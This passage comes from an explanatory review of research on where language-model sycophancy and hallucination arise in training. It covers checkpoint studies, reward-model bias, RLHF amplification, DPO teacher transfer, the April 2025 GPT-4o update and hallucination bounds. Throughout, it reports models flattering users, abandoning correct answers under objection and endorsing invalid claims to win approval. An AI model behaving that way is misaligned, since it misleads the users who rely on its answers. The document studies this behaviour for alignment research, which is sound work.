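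SmolLM3 has an extra stage of training on worked reasoning between the base model and SFT. That stage raised agreement with the user's opinions from 71% to 96%, the highest of any checkpoint. But the same checkpoint abandoned correct answers after only 24.5% of rebuttals, the lowest rate of any, so it is hard to call it either sycophantic or not. SFT then more than doubled that rate, to 53.4%. The table doesn't show this increase because it compares SFT with the base model, whose rate was even higher.

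### Scoring the training data

Benchmarks show when the scores change, but not which data changed them. Yang and colleagues therefore scored the data along their sycophancy direction, taken from the final model. For a training example *x*, the score is:

$$s(x) = (\bar a(x) - \mu)\cdot \hat v$$

Here ā(x) is the model's average activation over the text, μ is the average over all the training data scored for that model, and v̂ is the direction, scaled to length 1. A positive score means an example activates the direction more than average training text does.

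SFT and preference data had similar average scores. The averages were equal in SmolLM3 (0.025), SFT was higher in Tülu 3 (0.014 against 0.001), and preference data was higher in OLMo 3 (0.066 against 0.052). In all three models, the four highest-scoring datasets were SFT datasets. The models were also trained on 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples as preference pairs, counting repeated passes over the data. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that models get most of their exposure to sycophancy during SFT.

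Exposure is a poor measure of influence here, because DPO learns from the difference between two responses. In all three models, the chosen responses scored higher on the sycophancy direction on average than the rejected ones, so preference training pushed the models towards it. A small, consistent difference could have more effect than a large number of SFT examples with no slant.

It is also unclear how well the score measures sycophancy. In OLMo 3, the highest-scoring dataset consists of school mathematics problems about invented characters, such as a beef farmer who weighs his herd to check a news report. Yang and colleagues note that high-scoring data often contains named people and cheerful words like "glad" and "fun", so the direction may partly reflect tone and subject. Adding the direction to SmolLM3's activations raised a judge's sycophancy rating from 23 to 50 out of 100, but in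 OLMo 3, at the layer used to score the data, the rating only rose from 27 to 28. Subtracting it did lower OLMo 3's rating, to 16. For Tülu 3, the ranking of datasets had a correlation of only 0.18 with the ranking from the base model's own direction.

The scores are only suggestive, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, because they measure how a finished model processes an example rather than how training on that example changed the model.

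### Sycophancy across 741 checkpoints

Huang and Cai covered far more of training, with 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages, including 504 from pretraining. Each trial begins with a short moral account, such as one by a person who put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. The user asks whether this was wrong or acceptable. The researchers write the assistant's first verdict, once as "wrong" and once as "acceptable", so every checkpoint starts from the same answers. The user then states the opposite opinion, objects without naming a verdict, or makes a neutral remark, and the model gives a second verdict.

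The neutral remark is there because models sometimes drop a verdict for no reason. At the end of its first pretraining stage, OLMo 3 7B did so 46% of the time. Huang and Cai subtract these flips from the ones that follow an opposing opinion:

$$\text{yielding} = P(\text{flip} \mid \text{opposing opinion}) - P(\text{flip} \mid \text{neutral remark})$$

In OLMo 3 7B, yielding, averaged over both starting verdicts and 240 accounts, rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within the first 2,000 of nearly 48,000 mid-training steps. Yielding is the rate at which the model flipped its verdict after an opposing opinion minus the rate after a neutral remark. The first rate rose from about 70% to 91%, and the second fell from 46% to about 32%, so some of the rise in yielding came from the model keeping its verdict more often when nobody disagreed. Deference in a single turn, where the model had no earlier verdict to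 reverse, barely changed. Mid-training seems to have affected how the model handled disagreement in conversation more than how much weight it gave to an opinion.

Instructions also enter OLMo 3's data during mid-training, which makes them an obvious possible cause of yielding, but they are only a small part of the new data. The evidence from other models is mixed. Apertus's pretraining data also included instruction-style text, yet yielding in its 8B model stayed low until SFT, which raised it from 0.10 to 0.27. K2-Horizon, a model with 3.7 billion weights, already yielded at its first available checkpoint and showed no trend over the 53 checkpoints before post-training. An ablation that removed the instructions from OLMo 3's mid-training would be a much better test of their effect.

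Post-training usually affected sycophancy less than OLMo 3's mid-training did. Across 29 lineages, yielding changed by a median of 0.11 between the base model and the released one, rising in some and falling in others. In OLMo 3 7B, it fell in the Instruct lineage and rose in the Think lineage, by about 0.15 or less in each.

Differences in method may explain why Yao and colleagues, by contrast, found that base models rarely gave up an answer after a bare objection. They counted only correct answers that the model had given itself. Huang and Cai's models had to defend both possible verdicts, including ones they would not have chosen, and dropping such a verdict may be a correction. Also, the rise from 0.24 to 0.59 is for users who state an opinion, which is a stronger prompt to switch than "Are you sure?"

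### Which questions a model gives in on

Two models can yield equally often but on different questions. Huang and Cai call a model's pattern of yielding across the 240 accounts its item map, and they tested how early in training they could predict the released model's map.

They made two predictions from each earlier checkpoint. The first used only its verdicts without pressure, since some accounts are easy to flip anyway. The second added the checkpoint's own item map. The score is the share of the remaining error that the map removes:

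$$I = 1 - \frac{\text{error with unpressured verdicts and map}}{\text{error with unpressured verdicts alone}}$$

For Tülu 3 8B, the base model's map reduced the prediction error by 3%, the SFT checkpoint's by 44% and the DPO checkpoint's by 85%. The error is the sum of squared errors on accounts not used to fit the prediction. Huang and Cai also tried sibling models, which start from the same base but go through different post-training. The best, Meta's Llama 3.1 assistant, reduced the error by only 19%.

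Two assistants built on Llama 3.1 8B responded very differently to the peanut story. When the user stated the opposite opinion, the flip rate rose from 12% to 94% for Hermes 3, while it rose from 49% to 60% for Meta's assistant.

The rise from 44% to 85% means that DPO changed much of the pattern SFT had left in Tülu 3. It does not mean that DPO created 85% of the pattern, since only RLVR separates the DPO checkpoint from the released model and one would expect the two to be alike. DPO also changed the pattern in OLMo 3 7B Instruct, where the SFT checkpoint's map removed 46% of the error and the DPO checkpoint's map removed 92%. This did not happen in OLMo 3 7B Think, where the figures were 92% and 93%. A preference stage can therefore change where a model gives in even when its average score hardly moves, and benchmarks like those of Yang and colleagues would miss that change.

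This matters to anyone checking a released model for weak spots. Huang and Cai tried to identify the fifth of accounts on which pressure had the largest effect on Tülu 3 70B. A list from the model's own DPO checkpoint was 90% correct, compared with 50% for a list from a sibling model and 20% for random picks.

### Two results for one DPO stage

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that preference training had a much larger effect. In their test, OLMo 3 7B abandoned 12% of its correct answers after SFT and 32% after DPO. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, DPO raised the rate only from 60.5% to 63.8%.

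The wording of the objections probably explains much of the difference. Blank and colleagues used 11 challenges, such as "Are you sure?" or a claim that the textbook disagrees, and none of them named another answer. Yang and colleagues' rebuttals always named a wrong answer, and the stronger ones added invented reasons or a fake citation. Half of these rebuttals came before the question rather than after the model's answer, so the score combines cases where the model abandoned its own answer with cases where it accepted the user's answer before giving one.

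Blank and colleagues also tried six challenges that did name a wrong answer, and every model's rate went up. If a rebuttal already sways the SFT checkpoint 60% of the time, testing with it may not reveal a change in how the model reacts to plain doubt.

The two studies also used different questions and answer formats. Blank and colleagues used 1,000 exam questions that all their models had answered correctly, and told the models to give only a short answer. Yang and colleagues allowed long answers and combined results from mathematics and medicine. During DPO, the share of correct answers that OLMo 3 abandoned rose by 6.6 points in mathematics but fell by 4.5 points in medicine. Neither team varied these features one at a time, so we can't say how much each contributed.

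The two studies agree that capitulation rose during DPO in OLMo 3 and fell during DPO in Tülu 3, and Yao and colleagues also found a fall in Tülu 3. The effect therefore depends more on the training recipe than on whether there is a preference stage. Retraining experiments by Blank and colleagues suggest that the key part of the recipe is the choice of models that write the preference responses.

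DPO can also raise capitulation in OLMo 3 Instruct even though post-training as a whole lowers it, as Huang and Cai found. The rebuttal scores in the table fall from 78.4% in the base model to 60.5% after SFT, then rise to 67.9% in the final model. A study would therefore find a decrease if it compared the final model only with the base model, but an increase if it started from the SFT model.

### Is RLHF the source?

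These results rule out the simple view that sycophancy comes from RLHF. In all three models that Yang and colleagues tested, most of the social sycophancy was present before preference training began, and Huang and Cai found deference and capitulation before post-training in most lineages. It is still plausible that preference training can greatly increase capitulation under some recipes. OLMo 3 is a good example when tested with Blank and colleagues' challenges.

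However, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 are only indirect evidence about RLHF itself, because people did not make the preference comparisons used to train them. A company that trains on its users' ratings might get a very different result. Older evidence on RLHF itself comes from Perez and colleagues, who found in 2022, according to Yao and colleagues, that it neither added to nor removed the agreement with users' opinions that large base models already showed. That finding covers only one developer's models and one form of sycophancy.

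RLHF could also contribute indirectly through the SFT data. Commercial models that had been through preference training wrote a sizeable part of that data. If preference training made them sycophantic, a student model could learn the habit during SFT, and a checkpoint comparison would then attribute it to SFT. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule this out. As a first check, they measured a public dataset of human preferences along their sycophancy direction, and it scored lower than both the SFT data and the preference data of all three models. This is weak evidence against an indirect influence, because the direction may partly track tone and the dataset may be very different from those that commercial developers use.

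## How does preference training make a model more agreeable?

Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons that Yang and colleagues made, so a good explanation should also cover the cases where it didn't. Researchers have described two mechanisms. The first is biased judgement, where the people or models that compare responses favour agreement and training strengthens that bias. The second is transfer from teacher models, where the student becomes more likely to give in because of which models wrote the responses, even if the judgements don't favour agreement.

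### Do judges favour agreement?

The main early evidence for biased judgement comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2024), an Anthropic study first released in October 2023. The researchers found several kinds of sycophancy in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. All five had been trained with human feedback, so the researchers looked for a cause in hh-rlhf, a public dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two responses.

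GPT-4 compared the responses in 15,000 of these pairs on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's beliefs. Sharma and colleagues then fitted a statistical model to predict the crowdworkers' choices from these features. It predicted 71.3% of held-out choices correctly, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion weights trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. But no single feature changed the chance that people preferred a response by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthfulness also made people more likely to prefer a response.

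"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested how crowdworkers and the reward model behind Claude 2 judged replies to 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space. The reward model preferred a persuasive reply that agreed with the user over a bare correction 95% of the time. That figure probably exaggerates the bias, because a judge could reasonably find a correction without reasons unhelpful. When the correction came with an explanation, the reward model usually preferred it, though it still chose the agreeing reply 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. Crowdworkers also usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The agreeing replies were unusually persuasive, since the researchers had picked each one from 4,096 attempts using another reward model.

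Optimizing against such a reward model had mixed effects. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model increasingly adjusted its feedback on a text to whether the user liked it, and more often repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But best-of-N sampling, which generates N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, made an earlier Claude model less likely to repeat users' mistakes or adopt their wrong answers, even with the same reward model. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so Sharma and colleagues concluded that pretraining and SFT probably contributed. This is a more modest claim than the common belief that sycophancy comes from RLHF.

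Agreement is only a problem when the user is wrong, and the crowdworker analysis did not separate these cases from those where the user is right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated them in hh-rlhf and two other datasets, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena collects votes from users of a public website, and Community Alignment collects choices from annotators in five countries. A language model rated how far each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the preferred response was more agreeable, minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable.

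| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In hh-rlhf, people favoured agreement mostly when the user was right. The exception was Chatbot Arena, whose voters clearly favoured responses that endorsed invalid moral claims, such as a poor justification for how the user had treated someone. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that even appropriate agreement could teach a model the wrong lesson if it learns that agreeing earns reward but not that the reward depends on the user being right. They did not train a model on these judgements, so we don't know how often models learn that lesson.

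Language models can be biased judges too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B with rewards from a language-model judge whose grading instructions were built around a value such as supportiveness or social harmony. Another model had written these instructions without any mention of sycophancy, but those for social harmony told the judge to reward replies that avoid contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". For each of 20 values, the researchers compared a judge that emphasised the value with one that favoured its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, models trained with the judges that emphasised the values wrongly agreed with users in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% for those trained with the opposing judges.

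The 3-point gap appeared in the same direction for all 20 values and was still growing when training ended. But the researchers had picked those values because they were likely to produce it, and 20 randomly picked values gave gaps in both directions. If a biased judge also caused the much larger rise in OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions during RLVR, the bias would have had to be stronger, or the training longer, than in this experiment.

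### How a slight preference can grow

A bias of a few points in the judgements can produce a much larger change in the model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, a different team from the one that studied in-context updating, analysed how this happens. They started from the usual goal of RLHF, which is to earn a high reward without moving too far from the starting model. If training reaches the best possible solution, the new probability of a response y to a prompt x is:

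$$p_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Here r is the reward, and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. As in DPO, β controls how closely the model stays to its starting point, so a smaller β means stronger optimisation. (Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse of this quantity.)

Suppose a user states something false, and the starting model agrees 30% of the time and corrects the user 70% of the time. Each agreeing response earns 0.5 more reward than each correction, and β is 0.25. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.5/0.25) = e², or about 7.39:

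$$\frac{0.30 \times 7.39}{0.30 \times 7.39 + 0.70} \approx 0.76$$

Agreement rises from 30% to 76% with a β of 0.25, but would rise only to 41% with a β of 1. The result also depends on how often the model agreed before preference training. A model that agreed 1% of the time would reach only 7% with a β of 0.25. This is one way an earlier training stage can affect how much damage a biased reward does.

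A modest bias among the judges is enough to produce a reward advantage of 0.5. Reward models usually assume that the chance of one response beating another is σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ is the same function as in DPO, so a difference of 0.5 means that judges pick the agreeing response 62% of the time. If they picked it 56% of the time, about the largest effect Sharma and colleagues found, agreement in this example would still rise from 30% to 53%. Real training may stop well short of the best possible solution, so these figures illustrate the mechanism rather than predict the size of the effect.

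In practice, rewards vary among agreeing responses and among corrections. To cover this, let A be 1 for a response that agrees with the user's false claim and 0 for one that doesn't. Shapira and colleagues proved that:

$$P_{\text{new}}(A=1) - P_{\text{old}}(A=1) = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}_{\text{old}}\!\big(A,\; e^{r/\beta}\big)}{Z}$$

The covariance is positive, and agreement rises, exactly when agreeing responses have a higher average value of e^(r/β) than corrections among the starting model's own responses. If optimisation is weak, this condition reduces to agreeing responses earning a higher average reward than corrections.

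Under strong optimisation, average rewards can mislead developers about whether training will make a model more agreeable. Suppose every correction earns a reward of 1, while 95% of agreeing responses earn 0 and the other 5% are charming enough to earn 3. Corrections have a much higher average reward, and under weak optimisation (β = 10) agreement falls slightly, from 30% to 28%. Under strong optimisation (β = 0.25), it rises to 98%, because training concentrates on the few agreeing responses with the highest reward.

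Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions and added either a user's wrong suggestion or an objection to the model's answer. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 responses that endorsed the user's error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with the reward models. Agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. As N grew, best-of-N sampling increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the rest, as the theory predicts.

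These reward models favoured correction on most prompts, and whether training makes a model more sycophantic overall may depend on which prompts it includes. This could help explain the mixed results of Sharma and colleagues. The test doesn't perfectly match the theory, because the researchers told the model whether to agree or correct, whereas the theory's condition concerns responses the starting model would write without such instructions.

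The theory doesn't explain why judges favour agreement. Shapira and colleagues suggest that judges may like supportive replies, or may share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes matter, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses. The Chatbot Arena result on invalid moral claims fits this, since Chatbot Arena users vote on replies to their own messages. But this is weak evidence, because the three datasets also differ in users, topics and instructions.

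### Subtracting a penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues also derived a correction to the reward. On prompts where the user's claim is false, it subtracts a penalty λ from every agreeing response:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = r - \lambda A, \qquad \lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \beta \log \frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

Here m₁ is the average of e^(r/β) over the starting model's agreeing responses, and m₀ is the average over its corrections. In the example with a constant advantage of 0.5, λ is 0.5 and agreement returns to 30%. Shapira and colleagues proved that, of all the ways to stop agreement from rising, this method changes the result of ordinary RLHF the least. It does not lower agreement below the starting level, so any sycophancy from pretraining or SFT would remain.

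They did not train a model with this penalty. To use it, a developer would need a reliable way to detect agreement and to know when the user is wrong. The detector would also have to keep working while the model trained against it. If it missed subtle endorsement, such as a reply that mentions only the evidence on the user's side, training could push the model towards giving such replies.

Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to recognise sycophancy inside a reward model, and subtracted its score from the reward. They tested this by requesting feedback on 300 poems after the user had said "I really like the poem" or "I really dislike the poem". Choosing the best of up to 32 responses made the feedback depend more on the user's opinion under the ordinary reward,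 and less under the corrected one. This is encouraging, but it covers only one form of sycophancy, and selecting among 32 finished responses gives a model far less opportunity to exploit errors in the probe than reinforcement learning would.

### A habit passed on by teacher models

In tests by Blank and colleagues, the rate at which OLMo 3 7B abandoned correct answers rose from 12% to 32% during DPO. Biased judgement poorly explains this rise, because no person or model judged the responses in about half of the preference pairs. In these 125,000 pairs, the developers had Qwen3-32B write every chosen response and Qwen3-0.6B write every rejected one. This method, called delta learning, assumes that a student model can learn from the difference in quality between two teacher models. For another 125,000 pairs, GPT-4.1 judged responses from a pool of 23 models. The remaining 10,000 pairs were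 longer conversations.

Blank and colleagues repeated the DPO stage on each large group separately. The delta-learning pairs raised the rate to 38%, and the GPT-judged pairs raised it to 21%. Under the same challenges, Qwen3-32B abandoned 13.6% of its correct answers and Qwen3-0.6B only 0.6%. The researchers therefore suspected that the student was learning the difference between these two teachers.

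To test this, they had nine models from the Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3 families write new responses to the same prompts, and trained 15 more students on different pairs of teachers. They compared each student's capitulation rate with ln(s_C/s_R), where s_C and s_R are the capitulation rates of the teachers that wrote the chosen and rejected responses. This log-ratio accounted for 76% of the variation between students (R² = 0.76). When they swapped the labels, so that Qwen3-0.6B's responses became the chosen ones, the student's capitulation rate fell to 0.6%.

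The use of a ratio follows from DPO. If one teacher writes all the chosen responses and another all the rejected ones, the reward that best explains the labels is the logarithm of how much more likely the chosen teacher was to write a given response than the rejected teacher. Training therefore pushes the student towards whatever the chosen teacher does more often than the rejected one, even if the chosen teacher does it rarely. This may be how a student reached 38% when its more sycophantic teacher was at 13.6%. However, the training prompts contain almost no users who object to an answer, so Blank and colleagues have to assume that the student extends the difference between its teachers to that situation.

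The swapped labels also lowered the student's accuracy on exam questions from 56% to 39%, partly because it often failed to give a readable answer. The student had become stubborn when the user objected without suggesting another answer, but it still gave in 82% of the time when the user named a specific wrong one.

Teacher size could also explain this, because the larger teacher was usually the more sycophantic one. Blank and colleagues don't separate the effects of size and sycophancy, but some of their results allow a comparison. All figures are percentages of correct answers that the student abandoned, and each student started at 12.5%.

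| Chosen teacher | Rejected teacher | Chosen teacher's rate | Rejected teacher's rate | Student's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-0.6B | 13.6 | 0.6 | 38.1 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-32B | 0.6 | 13.6 | 0.6 |
| OLMo 2 32B | OLMo 2 7B | 27.1 | 46.4 | 11.9 |
| OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 32B | 46.4 | 27.1 | 17.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-4B | 5.3 | 6.7 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B | 6.7 | 5.3 | 6.6 |

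In the OLMo 2 pairs, the smaller teacher is more sycophantic, and the student's sycophancy rate follows the teachers' sycophancy rather than their size. But in the pairs of Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-4B, the 14B model gave in slightly less often than the 4B model, yet using it for the chosen responses doubled the student's rate. Some other difference between large and small teachers must therefore matter too. One untested possibility is obedience, since several of the challenges order the model to correct itself, and a student that learned to follow instructions more readily would comply more often.

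The contrast between chosen and rejected responses matters more than the chosen responses alone. When Blank and colleagues used only the chosen responses from the full dataset for more SFT, the rate rose from 12.5% to 21.3%, less than half the increase from DPO. In their tests, six other methods that learn from both good and bad examples (KTO, two versions of APO, IPO, ORPO and SimPO) produced rates between 32% and 45%, all at least as high as DPO's. The highest rate is less reliable because that model gave no readable answer to about half of the challenges. ORPO and SimPO work without a frozen copy of the starting model, so the copy used in DPO can't be the cause of the increase.

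### Almost nothing to see in the pairs

A developer who read through OLMo 3's preference data would probably not notice a problem. Only 4% of the pairs contain a multi-turn conversation. Blank and colleagues found just 11 pairs in which the user corrected a factual point, and the assistant didn't give up a correct answer in any of them. They then had Claude Sonnet 5 rate agreement in the whole dataset. About 6% of responses endorsed a view the user had expressed, and the share was slightly lower among chosen responses than rejected ones.

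The ratings can also be used to test the biased-judgement explanation. When only one response in a pair endorsed the user's claim, that response was chosen 10.6% of the time if the claim was false and 87.3% of the time if it was true. These labels favour accuracy, so under Shapira and colleagues' theory, training on them should make a model less likely to endorse false claims. That may have happened when a user simply stated a false claim, but the model still became more likely to abandon a correct answer after an objection.

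No obvious examples stood out, so Blank and colleagues used data attribution to look for the responsible pairs. They measured how the model's activations changed between SFT and DPO when users challenged its answers, then searched for training pairs whose chosen and rejected responses differed in the same direction. Removing the 60,000 highest-ranked pairs and retraining did not lower the rate, although the method has worked for other behaviours.

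Another method scored delta-learning pairs by how strongly they favoured responses that the model would be more likely to write if told to yield to social pressure. Under OLMo 3's own training settings, a student trained on the 25,000 highest-scoring pairs was no more sycophantic than one trained on 25,000 random pairs.

Random samples show why filtering was unlikely to work. Training on 10,000 random delta-learning pairs gave a rate of 14%. The rate rose to 27% with 50,000 pairs and 31% with 75,000, about the same as the official DPO checkpoint. If the tendency is spread this evenly across the data, the roughly 200,000 pairs left after filtering are more than enough to teach it. Developers would have to change how they make the pairs, for instance by choosing teachers with similar capitulation rates, as Blank and colleagues suggest.

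Tülu 3 is a good test of that conclusion because a GPT model chose the better and worse responses in all its preference data, and the responses came from a varied pool of models. With these pairs, the capitulation rate fell from 11.4% after SFT to 7.0% after DPO. Blank and colleagues then kept Tülu 3's prompts and SFT checkpoint but had Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B write the responses, and the rate rose to 27.0%. This is strong evidence that how developers make the pairs can determine whether DPO raises or lowers capitulation.

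The effect is specific to objections that don't name another answer. When the user named a wrong answer, OLMo 3 gave in 97.5% of the time after SFT and 96.7% after DPO, but there was little room for an increase. Tülu 3's rate fell from 71% to 60% with the same Qwen pairs that made it more sensitive to objections that didn't name an answer. Blank and colleagues trained only students with 7 or 8 billion weights and tested them only on multiple-choice questions, so it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or in open-ended conversations.

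### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy after a training change involves user feedback. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version the next day.

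OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published within days, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The later account explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the combined effect of this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings sometimes favour agreeable replies.

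Under the theory of Shapira and colleagues, a change in weights could have this effect. Suppose the main reward scores corrections 0.4 higher than agreement, and the user ratings score agreement 0.6 higher than corrections. If the main reward has three quarters of the weight, corrections score 0.15 higher overall. If the two have equal weight, agreement scores 0.1 higher, and training pushes the model towards agreement. Shapira and colleagues expect the strongest bias when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the reply, as happens with thumbs ratings.

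User approval also influenced the decision to release the update. In small trials, users seemed to like the new model, and the results of OpenAI's standard tests looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead. Choosing between versions by how much users like them is a further round of preference selection, which can favour a sycophantic model even if the training rewards don't.

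The incident makes it plausible that rewards from user feedback can increase sycophancy in a widely used product, but it can't show how much the thumbs ratings contributed. The same update changed how the model used memory and added fresher data. OpenAI, in what it described as an early assessment, said that each change had looked beneficial by itself but that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. Neither account includes sycophancy scores for the model before and after the update, or for a version trained without the new reward. Retraining with only the thumbs signal removed would show its contribution, but outsiders can't do this because OpenAI has not released the data or the checkpoints.

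## Why does pretraining produce false statements?

Sycophancy depends on something the user says, but a model can hallucinate without any such cue, partly because of pretraining. Pretraining teaches a model the errors in web text, and it would lead to false statements even if all of that text were true, because predicting text well and writing true text are different tasks.

A model can predict text as well as possible and still write false statements. Suppose a new document gives the name of a chemist the model has never encountered, followed by "was born on." A date will almost certainly come next, so the best prediction spreads the probability over all 365 dates. "I don't know" would be a poor prediction because biographies hardly ever continue that way. If the model writes the sentence itself, it picks one of the dates and is wrong 364 times out of 365.

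### A bound from facts seen only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) turned this idea into a lower bound on how often a base model makes things up. Its assumptions favour the model. The training set is a random sample of n documents, each document states at most one fact, and every stated fact is true. The facts are also arbitrary, such as what a certain person had for lunch last Tuesday, so nobody could work them out from other facts. Arithmetic is excluded because a model can learn its rules.

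The bound depends on how many facts the training data lack. Nobody can count these directly, but Good-Turing estimation infers their share from the facts that appear exactly once. For example, suppose a collector has 100 butterflies, 20 of which are the only one of their species in the collection. If she takes out one at random, there is a 20% chance that the other 99 include none of its species. The chance that her next catch belongs to a new species should therefore also be about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the factual statements in the training data are the only mention of their fact, about 20% of the factual statements in new text will contain facts the model has never seen.

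The other ingredient is calibration, which here concerns what the model generates and not the confidence it expresses. Among statements that a calibrated model generates with probability z, the average probability in real text is also z. Such a model must give unseen statements, taken together, roughly as much probability as real text gives them, or more. But it can't tell which of them are true, and the false ones are far more numerous, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods. With 99% confidence, the hallucination rate h satisfies:

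$$h \;\ge\; m - c - 300\,\frac{V}{E} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here m is the number of facts seen exactly once, divided by n, and c is the model's miscalibration on a scale from 0 to 1. V is the number of true statements of the relevant kind, and E is the number of plausible false ones. With a million documents, the last term is only 0.007.

The bound also needs a regularity condition. Given the training data, every unseen statement must be equally likely to be true and have the same expected probability in real text. Kalai and Vempala allow some departure from this, but it makes the V/E term larger. If statements are equally likely to be true but may differ in how often text mentions them, that term also grows with the size of the corpus. *Innovation* (2026) notes that the bound becomes vacuous once the corpus is large enough.

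Kalai and Vempala describe a simple model that repeats a random seen fact with probability 1 − m and invents a random unseen statement with probability m. This model is almost perfectly calibrated and hallucinates at a rate of at most m, so no one can prove a much higher minimum rate in general.

The predicted hallucination rate varies with the kind of fact. If half of all posts about someone's lunch are the only record of that lunch, a calibrated model would make up about half of the lunch posts it writes. Titles of research articles usually appear in several places, such as CVs and publication indexes, so the bound does not explain why models invent references, which is one of their best-known failures. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited model capacity may be the cause.

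### Generating valid text is at least as hard as recognising it

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, derived a more general bound by comparing generation with a yes-or-no task. A classifier sees a statement and decides whether it is valid. Half of the test statements come from error-free training text, and the other half are random picks from E plausible errors. Any language model can serve as this classifier if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/E. If q is the share of statements it misclassifies, then:

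$$h \;\ge\; 2q - \frac{V}{E} - c$$

Now h covers errors of any kind, and c is a weaker measure of miscalibration. It compares the total probability of all statements above the threshold under the model with their total probability in real text.

The proof considers the classifier's two possible mistakes:

- It can accept an error. If k errors lie above the threshold, the classifier accepts a share k/E of all errors. Each of the k has a model probability above 1/E, so the model generates one of them with a probability of at least k/E.
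- It can reject a valid statement. The share of real text below the threshold differs by at most c from the probability that the model generates something below it. Whatever the model generates there is either an error or one of at most V valid statements, which have a combined probability of no more than V/E.

Each half of the test has half the weight, so the two shares add up to 2q. The probability of generating an error above the threshold and the probability of generating one below it add up to h, which gives the bound.

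For facts without any pattern, the classifier can only guess, so q approaches one half and h approaches 1. The same inequality applies when a pattern exists but the model is too simple to learn it. For example, a model that uses only the last two words has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind" after "completely out of". If both are equally common, it is wrong at least half the time. More facts would not have helped DeepSeek-V3 count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". It answered 2 or 3 when Kalai and colleagues asked, while DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out in its reasoning, counted correctly.

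Pretraining should make c small. If a model gave too much or too little probability to the statements above the threshold, rescaling their probabilities would lower its loss, so training should make that adjustment. Kalai and colleagues support this with a chart showing that GPT-4's answers to multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. This evidence is indirect, since choosing among four letters is much simpler than generating free text.

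### Birthdays with 20% seen once

Kalai and colleagues also give a version for questions with a single correct answer. With 99% probability:

$$h \;\ge\; m - \frac{2}{E} - \frac{35 + 6\ln n}{\sqrt{n}} - c$$

Suppose the training text gives 100 million birthdays, and 20 million of these are the only mention of that person's birthday. Then m is 0.20. Each person has 364 wrong dates, so the bound subtracts about 0.005 for 2/E, and then about 0.015 for the next term. A perfectly calibrated model must give a wrong date at least 18% of the time. Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated model can keep its rate to about 20%, so the bound could not be much higher. With only a million birthdays and the same m, the bound falls to about 8%. The 2023 bound guarantees no errors in this example, because it subtracts 300 × 1/364, or about 0.82, which is larger than m.

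The 20% figure assumes that users ask about each person as often as the training text mentions them, so questions about famous people carry more weight. The unavoidable errors concern people whose birthdays the text never gives. A model could memorise every birthday it saw once and still make these errors, because the birthdays seen once are only used to estimate how many are missing.

A model can avoid the bound by abstaining. A program that looks up a fixed list of answers and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates, though it is a badly calibrated model of text. The 2025 analysis counts "I don't know" as a valid answer, but a calibrated base model gives it only about as often as it appears in the training text. Later training could change that, although Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests reward guessing. The birthday estimate doesn't apply to a model with a search tool,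 because a search can supply a date missing from the training text.

### Changing how many facts appear once

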